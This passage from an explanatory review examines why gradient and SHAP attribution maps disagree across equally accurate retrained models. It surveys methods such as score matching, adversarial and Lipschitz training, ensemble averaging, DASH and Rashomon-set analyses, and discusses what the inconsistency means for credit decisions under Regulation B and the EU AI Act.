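The first term encourages peaks at real images, and the second encourages flatness there. Neither requires the constant that makes the density add up to 1, which would be impractical to compute. Srinivas and Fleuret added this objective when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They trained a second network to push the first term in the opposite direction, and a third with only a gradient-norm penalty.

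To evaluate the implicit densities, they started from random images, used each network's gradients to increase the logit for an intended class, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the result as that class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% | Noisy |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% | Clearer, closer to the object |
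| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% | Clearer, closer to the object |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% | Noisiest |

The network with the noisiest maps was more accurate than the score-matched one, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the structure in the maps. The maps also differed in how well they identified unimportant pixels. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value, the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks lost the least accuracy.

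They then used all four networks' maps to choose which pixels to delete for the standard network. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks worked better than the standard network's own, so these maps probably reflect where the object is in the image as much as how the networks compute their answers.

The hypothesis explains the deliberately altered networks better than ordinary ones. The standard network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its density was a poor model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret do not settle why ordinary training would produce a realistic density, though they mention that stochastic gradient descent may act as a weak gradient penalty.

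Off-manifold robustness offers a simpler explanation of why the gradient-penalised network's generated images improved, even though its training didn't target density. If the network's gradient has only a small component normal to the image manifold, following it stays closer to realistic images. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because score matching also penalises the gradient's length. With other settings, a score-matched network reached 85.64% on the generated images, higher than the gradient-penalised network.

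The two accounts also imply different maps. Suppose two classes are equally common, x1 is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and x2 is standard normal in both. The true log-odds are 2x1, so x2 is irrelevant to the class. But a logit that matched the density of the first class perfectly would have the gradient (1 − x1, −x2). At (1, 2) this is (0, −2), which gives all the weight to the irrelevant feature. Perfect density matching would make every network's logit map the same, but that map would describe the data and could miss what separates the classes.

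Srinivas and colleagues address this by dividing an image into signal, which carries information about the class, and distractor, which doesn't. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier's probabilities lies entirely in the signal. The data don't define that classifier off the data manifold, so they extend it using a noisy version of the data distribution. The resulting gradient is unique only for a given choice of noise.

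### Do the maps highlight what matters?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested how far the apparent structure can be trusted. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one network on images that kept only the top few per cent of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom few per cent. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

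Standard ResNets' gradients were used to rank the pixels of images in CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Whenever under 40% of the pixels were kept, models retrained on the highest-ranked pixels were less accurate than models retrained on the lowest-ranked ones. The gradients of standard fully connected networks mostly ranked pixels no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST, though they were informative on photographs of house numbers. Networks trained adversarially, on inputs altered to cause the largest possible error, gave useful rankings on all four data sets.

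Real photographs don't come with a record of which pixels matter, so Shah and colleagues built images by stacking two blocks, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a fixed pattern, in either order. Both standard and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

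The standard networks' maps were also correct when the digit was always on top. Shah and colleagues call the original failure feature leakage because the map for one image also highlights places where other images have their digits. They prove that, for a simplified version of the data, an infinitely wide network that separates the classes by the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients in every block where a digit might appear.

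Leakage also shows that agreement between retrained networks doesn't make their explanations correct. Because leakage comes from the data set and not the random start, the networks could all highlight the same wrong block.

### Sensible, stable or in agreement?

Work on robust training tends to run together three different outcomes:

- The map looks sensible, for example because it is sparse or follows the object's outline.
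- The map is stable, so a little noise in the input barely changes it.
- The map agrees with those of retrained networks that make the same predictions.

Training solves the problem of equally good models only if retrained networks produce gradient maps that agree. Sparsity and stability under input noise don't guarantee this agreement. For example, the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perfectly sparse maps that no input noise can change, but the two maps highlight different inputs.

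*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) compared saliency maps from standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an extra block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser and more stable under input noise, and blurring improved their stability further.

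Adversarial training also made the maps change more relative to how much the logits changed. On Fashion-MNIST, this measure (lower is better) rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for plain gradients, and blurring reduced it only to 11.8. In a study, 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating rose from 2.08 out of 5 for standard networks to 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. Bhusal and colleagues did not compare the maps of retrained copies.

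### Direct measurements across models

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, compared separately trained networks. They divided each data set into five parts and trained five networks, each on a different combination of four parts. For every image, they compared the maps of two networks, at least one of which had not trained on that image. They measured the distance between maps as 1 minus the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation.

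On CIFAR-10, researchers compared ResNet-18 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the distance the input moves. All the networks had accuracies within 4 points of 78%. When both networks in a pair classified an image correctly, the attribution maps of the 1-Lipschitz networks were more similar to each other than those of the ResNets for every attribution method except Grad-CAM++.

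The second measure, relative consistency, tests whether two networks' maps are closer to each other when both networks are right than when only one is. It is 1 if a distance threshold separates the two cases perfectly and 0 if no threshold separates them better than chance.

| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
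| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Maps can differ considerably even with a score of 0.90. If the correlation were always 0.4 when both networks were right and 0.3 otherwise, relative consistency would be a perfect 1. The first measure is closer to plain agreement, but it uses the absolute value, so it counts a map and its exact reverse as the same. Still, both measures improved for six of the seven methods, which is the best direct evidence here that constraining a network brings its maps closer to those of its retrained copies. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same analysis and reaches the same conclusion.

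A Lipschitz limit restricts the gradient's length, not its rate of change, so the bound √(2eM) doesn't explain the improvement. A tight limit can help because fitting the data uses up nearly all the slope it allows, leaving almost none for normal directions. In the duplicated-feature example, a limit of 1 on the gradient's length still allows every perfect fit from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but a limit of 0.71 allows only those close to (0.5, 0.5).

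Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) measured how smoothness and weight decay affect the stability of gradients in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*. They trained small networks on tabular data, changed the data slightly and retrained. On a table of national life expectancy, the average distance between the old and new gradients was 0.150 with ReLU, 0.102 with softplus at β = 10 and 0.076 at β = 5. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.01 with ReLU reduced the distance from 0.295 to 0.003. Test accuracy stayed about the same.

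Some of that last reduction may occur only because weight decay shrinks all the gradients. But the sign agreement of the top five features, which doesn't depend on scale, also improved with more weight decay and with smoother networks. Training the original network longer made agreement worse.

Meyer and colleagues started both training runs from the same random weights because they knew that attributions change with the seed. Their experiment therefore leaves out the source of randomness that mattered most for tabular data in Apicella and colleagues' comparison. Their theory has a similar gap. It bounds how far the weights move when the data change, but it assumes that training always finds a unique minimum, and neural networks usually have many.

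Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, come closer to a theory of which model robust training selects. They study two-layer ReLU networks under a variant of adversarial training with weight decay. As the data and the network grow and both penalties shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises the average size of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. For the usual attacks, which may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

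This explains why the maps are sparse, but it doesn't guarantee that retrained networks agree. The sum of absolute weights is 1 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so this penalty rules out (5, −4) but doesn't distinguish between the other three. In the linear case, the complexity term is a multiple of the weight vector's ordinary length, so it favours (0.5, 0.5). For nonlinear networks, the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique minimiser. It also concerns the networks' outputs, averaged over inputs, and outputs can converge while a ripple still makes the gradients differ.

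Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and found almost the same average sparsity each time, but equally sparse maps could still highlight different pixels. Srinivas and colleagues used ten seeds, but they compared average robustness and resemblance to a diffusion model's gradients, not the maps from different networks. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train standard and robust networks on the same data with many seeds, match their accuracy, and compare their maps for the same images.

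### What it costs

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the method and its strength. Srinivas and Fleuret's gradient penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.4 percentage points. Score matching lowered it by 5.8 points in the main experiment but by 2.6 at the setting that produced the most recognisable images.

Adversarial training cost Bhusal and colleagues much more:

| Data set | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
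|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Training against weaker attacks reduces accuracy less. Lunk and colleagues found that training with a small attack budget kept accuracy close to that of standard training and still made the gradients sparser.

Fel and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ResNets of similar accuracy, but those ResNets were only about 78% accurate on CIFAR-10, while Bhusal and colleagues' standard ResNet reached 90.9%. The comparison doesn't show whether a 1-Lipschitz network could match a more accurate ResNet.

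Adversarial training is also slow. Bhusal and colleagues used 40 attack steps for each update on the two smaller data sets, and every step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training took about 41 times the computation of ordinary training. Score matching would normally need two extra backward passes to estimate the second derivatives, but Srinivas and Fleuret's approximation replaces them with one extra forward pass.

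Developers have to apply all of these methods before anyone relies on the model. A bank that has already rejected applicants with a standard network can train a smoother one with the same accuracy, but the new network's gradients won't explain how the old one reached its decisions.

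## Does combining many models settle the explanation?

If one network's map depends on its random start, we can train many networks and either average their maps or report only what all the maps have in common. Both approaches make explanations more reproducible. However, a combined map shows how a decision came about only if the same combination of networks made that decision.

### Averaging the maps

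The gradient of an average of several models' outputs is the average of their gradients. If a bank scores applicants with the average of 20 networks' scores, the average of the 20 score gradients is a faithful map of the bank's model. If the bank uses only one of the networks, the average describes a model the bank doesn't use. For example, the duplicated-feature models (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the average map (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't show that the first model ignores feature 2.

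The gradients also have to match how the ensemble (the set of combined models) makes its predictions. If the ensemble averages probabilities, its gradient is the average of the probability gradients, not of the logit gradients. If the networks vote on a label, no average gradient describes the decision exactly, because the result of a vote changes only in jumps.

Averaging reduces the noise left over from the models' random starting weights. In the linear duplicated-feature model, the leftover difference between the two weights is as likely to be positive as negative, so over many runs the average map approaches (0.5, 0.5), the part that the data determine. In the two-layer networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, the leftover parts from different runs point in unrelated directions, so averaging over 25 networks would shrink the leftover part to about a fifth of its size. Unlike projection,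 averaging doesn't require estimating the tangent directions.

However, averaging can't remove a bias that all the runs share. In the loan example, the data determine only that the score rises by 0.1 when income rises by 1 and tax by 0.4. If the starting weights average zero, plain gradient descent gives average weights of (0.086, 0.034) for income and tax. Adam changes both weights by the same amount, so its average is about (0.071, 0.071). Thousands of runs with either optimiser would produce a very stable average, but the two averages would divide the credit between income and tax differently, for reasons unrelated to the data.

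### How quickly do the averages agree?

Suppose each network's map is a shared map plus independent noise. If two single maps have a correlation of r, the shared map accounts for a fraction r of each map's variance, and noise accounts for the other 1 − r. Averaging n maps leaves the shared part alone and divides the noise variance by n, so the correlation between two such averages is

r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

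For r = 0.25, which is about what Black and colleagues found for German Credit, this gives:

| Models in each average | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Black and colleagues report that averaging the maps of 5 to 20 networks doubled agreement on their key measures, on average across data sets. They describe the increase as linear in the number of networks, but the formula predicts large gains from the first few networks and small ones after that. A correlation also can't keep rising linearly, because it can't exceed 1.

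Averages can agree closely even when the networks have no map in common. Suppose an image has 100 pixels. Half of all networks highlight only the 10 pixels that show a car's wheels, and the other half highlight only the 10 that show its headlights. The correlation between two single maps is then 0.44 on average, and between two 15-network averages it is typically about 0.92. The average map highlights wheels and headlights equally, although no network uses both. Reporting how much each pixel's score varies between networks would show that something is wrong, but sorting the maps into groups before averaging them would also distinguish two clusters from ordinary noise.

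### Abstaining when the vote is close

Black and colleagues also introduced selective ensembles, in which each retrained network votes for a class. The ensemble abstains if a statistical test shows that the top class's lead over the runner-up could easily have come from tossing a coin. At the 5% level they used, ten networks give an answer if they split 9 to 1 but not if they split 8 to 2. Five networks can never give an answer, even if they all agree, because five coin tosses all match 6.25% of the time.

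For any input, the test has at most a 5% chance of returning a class other than the one retrained networks choose most often. In the experiments, no two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test input. With ten networks, they abstained on 29% of German Credit applicants and on 3% to 6% of inputs in the other six data sets. They abstained more often for younger German Credit applicants (33%) than older ones (25%).

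Abstaining on some inputs made the maps for the remaining inputs agree more, but the effect was marked only where abstention was common, as on German Credit. At least part of this gain comes from leaving out the inputs with the least stable maps, which doesn't make the other maps any more stable. The test also uses only labels, so a selective ensemble can pass it and return an answer even when its members' maps conflict, as they did on Seizure.

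### DASH

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which averages explanations without changing the model in use. The analyst trains several models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each one, and averages these values over the models. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9 between related features, the order of two such features flipped 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. Resampling the explanation of a single model didn't help (18.8%), because it addresses only the noise in estimating that model's scores.

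The number of models required depends on how close two features are. Let Δ be the gap between their average importances and σ the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between them. The average difference over M models then has a standard deviation of σ/√M. If it is roughly normally distributed, it has the wrong sign at most 5% of the time when Δ is at least 1.645 times this standard deviation, so

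M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

For the least stable pair of features in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so the formula requires about 120 models. It predicts that the pair will flip 23% of the time with 25 models and 14% of the time with 50. Caraker and colleagues report that the pair flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models but never with 50. One of their checks drew its ensembles from a pool of 50 models. If this result came from the same pool, the lack of flips with 50 models may be weak evidence of stability, because drawing 50 models without repeats gives the same ensemble every time.

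They suggest estimating σ and Δ from a pilot run of five models, which is too few for close pairs. With five models, the estimate of Δ/σ has a standard error of about 0.45, three times the true value here. An estimate of 0.6 would not be unusual, and eight models would then seem to be enough.

If two features are interchangeable, each is more important in about half of the models, so their expected averages are equal. The averages are exactly equal only if each feature leads in the same number of models, which rarely happens with random seeds. In practice, DASH reports a tie when the averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie can therefore mean that the features are interchangeable or just that the analyst trained too few models to detect a difference.

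DASH averages absolute values, so its scores generally don't describe the averaged model either. The duplicated-feature models (5, −4) and (−4, 5) average to (0.5, 0.5), but their absolute weights average to (4.5, 4.5). Both pairs correctly show a tie, but the second overstates the averaged model's response to each feature by a factor of nine.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models. They also describe a version that starts with five and trains more only if some pairs remain unclear, which would need about 12 models on average across the 37 data sets they considered. Training this many models takes little compute for a small table of data but far too much for a large language model. Their full procedure also varies the training settings and picks models that use the features differently. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the full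 procedure clearly beat plain retraining on only one of three real data sets.

### Reporting only what the models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep only the statements that hold in every good model, rather than averaging the models' explanations. They illustrate this with five neural networks trained on artificial data in which two features, x1 and x2, play exactly the same role and a third, x3, matters less. For one input, the average SHAP scores across the networks were 3.90 for x1, 4.65 for x2 and 2.23 for x3, which ranks x2 first.

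The method compares one pair of features at a time:

- x1 scored higher than x3 in all five networks, so the explanation places x1 above x3.
- x2 also scored higher than x3 in all five, so it places x2 above x3.
- x2 scored higher than x1 in four networks and lower in the fifth, so it leaves x1 and x2 unordered.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs undecided. The fifth network had the second-lowest test error of the five, so there was no good reason to override it by majority vote. A fourth feature had no effect on the target. Its score did not have the same sign in every network, so it was left out of the explanation.

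A partial order ranks fewer pairs of features than averaging does. Laberge and colleagues prove that it never contradicts the ranking from averaging, provided the set of good models includes all the averaged ones.

For some types of model, researchers can check every member of the Rashomon set instead of a sample. In linear regression the set is an ellipsoid, so they can calculate the highest and lowest value of any weighted sum of the coefficients. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the best coefficients are (0.5, 0.5), and the tolerance on the squared error is 0.01. Either coefficient can then lie anywhere between −0.21 and 1.21, so even its sign differs among the good models. But the sum of the two coefficients always lies between 0.90 and 1.10, so the features' combined effect is known much more precisely than the effect of either one alone.

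Their demonstration on house prices avoided this difficulty by removing one feature from every highly correlated pair before training. For one expensive house, overall quality was then the most important feature in every model within the chosen tolerance, but the order of three other features differed between models. A looser tolerance admits more models, so fewer statements hold for all of them.

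### Importance as a distribution

Requiring every good model to agree on a statement lets a single unusual model rule it out. The set of good models can also be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples of a 124-row data set and found between ten and over ten thousand good decision trees in each. In one resample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, so some of them didn't rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them relied on it.

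Their method therefore reports how often each level of importance occurs:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original rows, with repeats allowed.
2. Find every good model for it and compute the variable's importance in each.
3. For each value k, record the share of these models in which the importance is at most k.
4. Repeat this many times and average the shares.

The method gives each resampled data set equal weight, however many good models it has. Estimating a share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 repetitions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents the method as one answer to the problem of researchers drawing different conclusions from the same data.

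Donnelly and colleagues used it to look for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of an importance above zero. The range of importance that Fisher and colleagues report would have been inconclusive, because it included zero in 96.2% of the resampled data sets.

They also prove that the distribution approaches the variable's true importance, but only if models with nearly the same losses as the true process also have nearly the same importances. Exact copies of a feature violate this condition. If the target depends only on feature 1, the model (0, 1) has the same loss as the true process but gives feature 1 no importance. The method also requires a complete list of the good models, which was available for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models when they published it. It measures a variable's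 importance over a whole data set, so it doesn't replace a map of a single prediction.

### Which models should we include?

Laberge and colleagues warn that sampling the Rashomon set by retraining with new seeds may understate how much good models can disagree. For example, if the starting weights of the linear duplicated-feature model have a standard deviation of 0.1, almost all runs end between (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), and they never get near (5, −4), which fits equally well.

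Whether retrained networks all agree also depends on the number of seeds. If two features swap ranks in 5% of retrained networks, five networks will all give the usual order 77% of the time, but 50 networks will do so only 8% of the time. Anyone who reports unanimous agreement should therefore say how many networks they checked.

In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (AISTATS 2026), Li, Barnard and Deng search directly for a small set of good models whose attributions differ as much as possible. On one artificial problem and five real data sets, their sampler found a similar or wider range of attributions with up to about 100 times fewer models than exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, which lists good decision trees.

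The approach works with any type of model, including neural networks, because it doesn't retrain anything. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024), Li, Barnard and Deng kept one trained model fixed and rescaled or shifted its inputs, one feature at a time. Each change that kept the loss within the tolerance gave another good model. They measured importance by shuffling features, not with gradients.

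The search therefore takes little compute, but it can reach only variants of the original model. Rescaling the inputs of the model (1, 0) can never produce (0, 1), because the weight on feature 2 stays at zero. Similarly, rescaling the input pixels of a network that responds only to wheels won't make it respond to headlights.

Finding every good neural network wouldn't solve the problem either. The full set would include models with small, fast ripples, so its members would agree on almost nothing about the gradient at a single point. A useful consensus therefore requires restricting the models, for example by limiting how quickly their slopes can change. Retraining with new seeds also restricts them, though only implicitly. It is the right choice for someone who wants to know whether an explanation will hold after the next routine retraining, but it is too narrow for someone who wants to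 know what the data imply.

### Agreement is not truth

Laberge and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely an arrested person is to reoffend. They trained regression models to imitate its scores from seven features, then compared a 22-year-old Black man with a 54-year-old white man who had a lower score. In the best model, part of the gap was attributed to race. Race's score had the opposite sign in some models within 2% of the best loss, but age was the most important factor in every model within that range.

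This shows that a model can approximate the COMPAS scores without counting the man's race against him, but COMPAS itself may still do so. It is one particular model with 137 inputs, and Laberge and colleagues caution against treating their results as facts about it. A bank could misuse the same kind of evidence to defend a model that penalises women. Other models that are equally accurate and don't penalise women would not excuse the bank's model, and a consensus explanation that leaves gender out would hide the problem.

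Consensus can also be wrong about the world, because models trained on the same data share its gaps and errors. If every photograph of a boat in a data set also shows water, good models may all rely on the water. Training more of them on the same photographs will make the average map more stable but won't correct that reliance.

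## What can someone relying on a single map conclude?

People use attribution maps to answer three different questions:

- What does this model respond to?
- What must any model of this accuracy use?
- What matters in the world?

Suppose the two identical features are a patient's drug dose and the number of pills on the patient's bill. The patient's improvement depends only on the dose. A model with the weights (0, 1) predicts the improvement perfectly from the bill, and its map correctly shows that the model responds to the bill. If only the bill changed, the prediction would change.

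The map doesn't show what every accurate model must use. The model (1, 0) fits the data just as well and ignores the bill. Every model that fits perfectly has weights that sum to 1, so it must use at least one of the two features, but neither feature is necessary. We can learn this only by looking at many models, as Fisher and colleagues do when they report a range for each feature's importance.

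The map also doesn't show what improves patients' health. A good model may use the bill, but billing patients for extra pills won't make them healthier. Knowing that every good model uses the dose or the bill doesn't show which one improves health either. We would need data in which the dose and the bill vary separately, for example from patients who received free pills.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives a real example from a credit data set with 23 features. The table shows how much each model's loss rose when one feature's values were shuffled.

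| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

For each of these features, at least one good model hardly relies on it. So a large score for the external risk estimate in the boosted trees' map doesn't mean that accurate predictions require that estimate.

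### Do conflicting maps show a real difference?

One view is that every map is true of its own model, so conflicting maps reveal real differences between models. Brunet and colleagues suggest that the conflicts may be "a consequence of high fidelity explanations", which should change when the model's function changes. They illustrate this by training 200 small networks on data with two features and keeping the most accurate 3%. At some inputs, these networks made nearly the same prediction, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

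One reader of Srinivas's post argued that much of the difference concerns inputs that never occur, and that gradients and LIME mostly describe regions "we don't actually care about".

Both views can be true of the same models, as they are of (1, 0) and (5, −4). The dispute is about whether the difference matters, which depends on whether such inputs will occur later. In the loan example, a small rise in the tax rate was enough to make two models disagree after they had agreed on every applicant.

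Some conflicts may not reflect any difference in the models' predictions, even on unrealistic inputs. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained networks to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 seeds for each of 100 data splits. In 79 of the splits, the SHAP scores of two to seven of the 100 networks formed a separate cluster and largely pointed in the opposite direction to the others. The two groups were about equally accurate. The SHAP scores explained one class's logit, while LIME scores, which explained the probability, showed no separate group.

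A term shared by both logits could cause this reversal. For example, the logits (x, −x) and (−x, −3x) give the same probabilities, but increasing x raises the first class's logit in one model and lowers it in the other. This is another reason to compare maps of probabilities or log-odds.

### A test with realistic changes

We can find out whether a conflict matters in practice by changing inputs in realistic ways and comparing the models' responses:

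1. Choose a change that really occurs. For a loan applicant, this could mean raising income and letting tax rise with it. For a photograph of a car, it could mean using another photograph in which a hedge hides the wheels.
2. Record how much each model's output changes.
3. Repeat the test with a change to one feature alone, and compare the results.

The models (1, 0) and (5, −4) respond differently if we raise only feature 1, but identically if we raise both features together. The second change is the realistic one, which supports the view that the conflict concerns only inputs that don't occur. By contrast, a network that relies on wheels and one that relies on headlights would respond differently to the car behind the hedge, and that difference matters because drivers often park behind hedges.

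The hard part is deciding which changes are realistic. Liao and Liang ran a test of this kind with edited documents, and language models with almost perfect accuracy responded to the same edit in opposite ways. This difference matters in practice only if the models are likely to be given similar documents in use.

The usual tests of faithfulness don't resolve the disagreement. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that they typically require known correct attributions or artificial data, or evaluate only one model. A map can pass a single-model test and still conflict with the map from an equally good model.

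### Choosing or building a model that is easier to explain

Srinivas concludes that developers should make interpretability "feasible by design" instead of hoping it arises naturally. He suggests extending the smoothness constraints that help with gradients to a network's internal features, but says it is an open question which constraints would work best.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* presents having many good models as a chance to choose one that people can understand. On the same credit data, a decision tree with only seven leaves was about 72% accurate, close to the accuracy of the best black-box models. We can read the reasons for a decision directly from such a tree, so we don't need an attribution map. If a program can list all the good trees, users can also pick one that meets other requirements, such as a fairness constraint.

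This is a convincing answer for tables of noisy data, the paper's main subject, but it is hard to apply to photographs or text. It also shows only what the chosen model responds to. Another seven-leaf tree could be equally accurate but yield different explanations.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) chose the concepts for explaining their model before they trained it. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections", and labelled the training text with them. Their model, Steerling-8B, calculates each logit as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. It also learns to fill in masked words during training, so it has already seen the kind of input produced by masking a word to measure its effect.

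They argue that retrained copies would have different parameters but share the same concepts, method of calculating contributions and meaning of a missing word. This should make explanations easier to compare, but doesn't guarantee matching scores. In the duplicated-feature model, two named terms add up exactly to the output, yet the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) divide the credit differently. Steerling-8B's scores also explain logits, so a term shared by all the logits could change them.

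The model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with about 58 for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to interpretability.

### Explaining a decision to an applicant

Brunet and colleagues measured how often an applicant would get a different explanation if a company switched to an equally good model. They used two credit data sets and one on car insurance claims. For each data set, they compared 100 networks that differed only in their random seed. They separately compared the best 36 of 1,224 models with various architectures and settings. They used Shapley values to explain the predictions for 1,000 people, with the same random samples for every model to keep sampling noise out of the comparison.

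The table shows how often two models' top three features differed, counting a change of sign as a difference. It also shows how often they contradicted each other, meaning that a feature in either top three raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

| Models compared | Result | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | Different top three | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
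| Different seeds | Contradiction | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Best of all settings | Different top three | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Best of all settings | Contradiction | 36.5% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Two models count as having different top threes even if they share two of the three features. The figures for different top threes also include cases where the two models made different decisions. With the threshold set to accept half of the applicants, this happened between 4% and 13% of the time, depending on the experiment. Even if the explanations differed in all of those cases, the top three on UCI Credit Card would still differ in at least 44% of the cases where two seeds gave the same decision. But the contradictions between seeds are rarer than the conflicting decisions, so they could all come from cases where the decisions differed.

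A stable prediction does not reliably indicate a stable explanation. On UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver, the correlation between how uncertain the models were about a person and how closely the models' explanations agreed ranged from −0.17 to 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so explanations there did tend to agree less when predictions were less certain.

Brunet and colleagues warn that these explanations may have very little value, or even cause harm, without a guarantee of how long the model will stay in use. For example, an applicant whose explanation lists too many credit accounts might close several, then reapply and find that a retrained model would have counted those accounts in their favour.

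### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or say how to request them. Telling the applicant that their score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. This requirement concerns the model that made the decision, so a lender that used one network can't safely take its reasons from the average map of 20 others.

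The commentary allows more than one method for choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. These two comparisons can give different main reasons for the same model. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. If people who just passed average 35 and 40, the main reason is income, where the gap is 15 points instead of 10. If all applicants average 40 and 55, the main reason is credit history, where the gap is 25 points instead of 20.

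Caraker and colleagues argue that retraining can make these notices arbitrary. In their example, income and debt-to-income ratio are each the top factor in about half of retrained models, so the reason given to a rejected applicant is a "coin flip". The example applies to two features of about equal importance, not to correlated features in general. Regulation B also doesn't require reasons to stay the same after retraining. Two notices could give different reasons and each accurately describe the model that produced it.

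Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as banks, to interpret the output. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and robustness, known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These instructions are for the organisations, not applicants, but Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

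Neither article mentions attribution maps or agreement between retrained models. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable SHAP rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). But that point concerns circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The next point covers risks to fundamental rights and supports their argument better, for instance if a bank relies on the rankings to check for discrimination. Under either point, the argument is still an interpretation of the Act.

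The Article 13 duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### From the model to the world

Researchers often train a model and then treat its most important features as discoveries about the world. Bensmail tested this practice on a large cancer dataset by fitting 10,000 logistic regressions to 1,000 genes, one for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 weight decay strengths. Models with strong and weak weight decay differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with strong weight decay, but in none with weak weight decay.

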